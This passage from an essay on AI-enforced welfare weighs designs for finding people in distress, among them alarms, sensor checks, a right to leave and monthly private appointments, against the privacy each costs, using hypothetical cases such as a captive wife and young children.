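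### Designs that need less watching

A floor could work with much less information than a freedom tag collects, but every such design leaves some people unprotected:

| Design | What the AI learns | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Help on request | What people choose to tell it | Infants, people who are unconscious or confused, people too frightened or ashamed to ask, and captives |
| An alarm that each person controls | Nothing until the person sets it off | People who never set one up, and anyone whose captor takes it away |
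| A check that reports only whether someone is below the floor | Yes or no | People whose distress the sensors miss, and people who are below the floor by choice |
| A guaranteed right to leave | That someone wants to go | Young children, people too ill to travel, people who won't leave a child behind, and captives |

Help on request suits Denis, who knows what the AI can do and doesn't want it. An alarm better protects someone with a foreseeable problem. Leila could ask the AI to check on her if she hasn't left the house for three days, then cancel the arrangement in the spring.

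The yes-or-no check is appealing because it can protect people who never ask for help. Sensors in the home would process everything locally and send a single signal when someone fell below the floor. But the sensors would still be in the bedroom, and the household would have to trust that nobody had changed what they transmit. The signal can also reveal something private. Ruth, who refuses morphine so that she can write to her children, would set it off every night unless the check accounted for her refusal. Hiding the recordings from the AI doesn't make the sensors more accurate, so false signals are as likely as before. They may be harder to correct, because nobody else can look at what produced them.

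A right to leave lets people escape both a cruel household and an AI guardian they dislike. To escape the AI, they would need places it doesn't watch. Those places would attract hermits and people who value privacy, but also anyone who wanted to hold another person prisoner. The AI could ask people privately at the border whether they were going willingly, and offer transport back at any time. It still couldn't know if someone who entered willingly was later locked in.

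Captives are the hardest case for all these designs. Suppose Marta's husband has locked her in a house and taken her alarm, and she can't reach the door or ask for help. A check might find her if he hasn't disabled the sensors. Unlike in Denis's case, rescuing her doesn't require overriding her wishes, and nearly everyone condemns what her husband is doing. Her case justifies looking into a private home if any welfare case does, but the AI can't know which home to look into without some information from all of them.

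One way for an AI to find people who have fallen below a welfare floor is to ask everyone the same questions at regular intervals. Each adult could spend a few minutes a month somewhere private, where the AI would ask whether they were free to leave home and whether they wanted help. It would keep no other record, and would follow up only if someone asked for help or didn't appear. If a man locked his wife in their home, the AI would notice when she missed her next appointment. That would take about two weeks on average, assuming he was equally likely to lock her in on any day of the month. With yearly appointments, it would take six months on average.

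Missed appointments would produce false alarms too. If one person in a hundred forgot, there would be 10,000 absences per million people each month, about as many as the first detector's false alarms. But the AI could ask again. If forgetting were independent each time, about 100 people would miss both appointments, and visiting each of them would be reasonable. People who wanted nothing to do with the AI would object to having to appear at all, and the hermit would have to come down from his mountain or accept a visitor. Required appointments would restrict everyone's freedom, though much less than a camera in every room.

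Marta might still go to the appointment and say that she is fine, because she believes her husband will hurt their children if she tells the truth. The AI could promise beforehand to take her and the children somewhere safe as soon as she spoke up, which would remove some of her reason for staying silent. The promise won't help if she has come to think that she deserves to be locked up. Young children can't take part in an appointment like this. Many of them already see teachers and doctors who can notice bruises or hunger, and the AI could make sure that every child regularly sees an adult from outside the household. That rule would take some privacy from parents, but children need the protection most because they can't ask for help or leave on their own.
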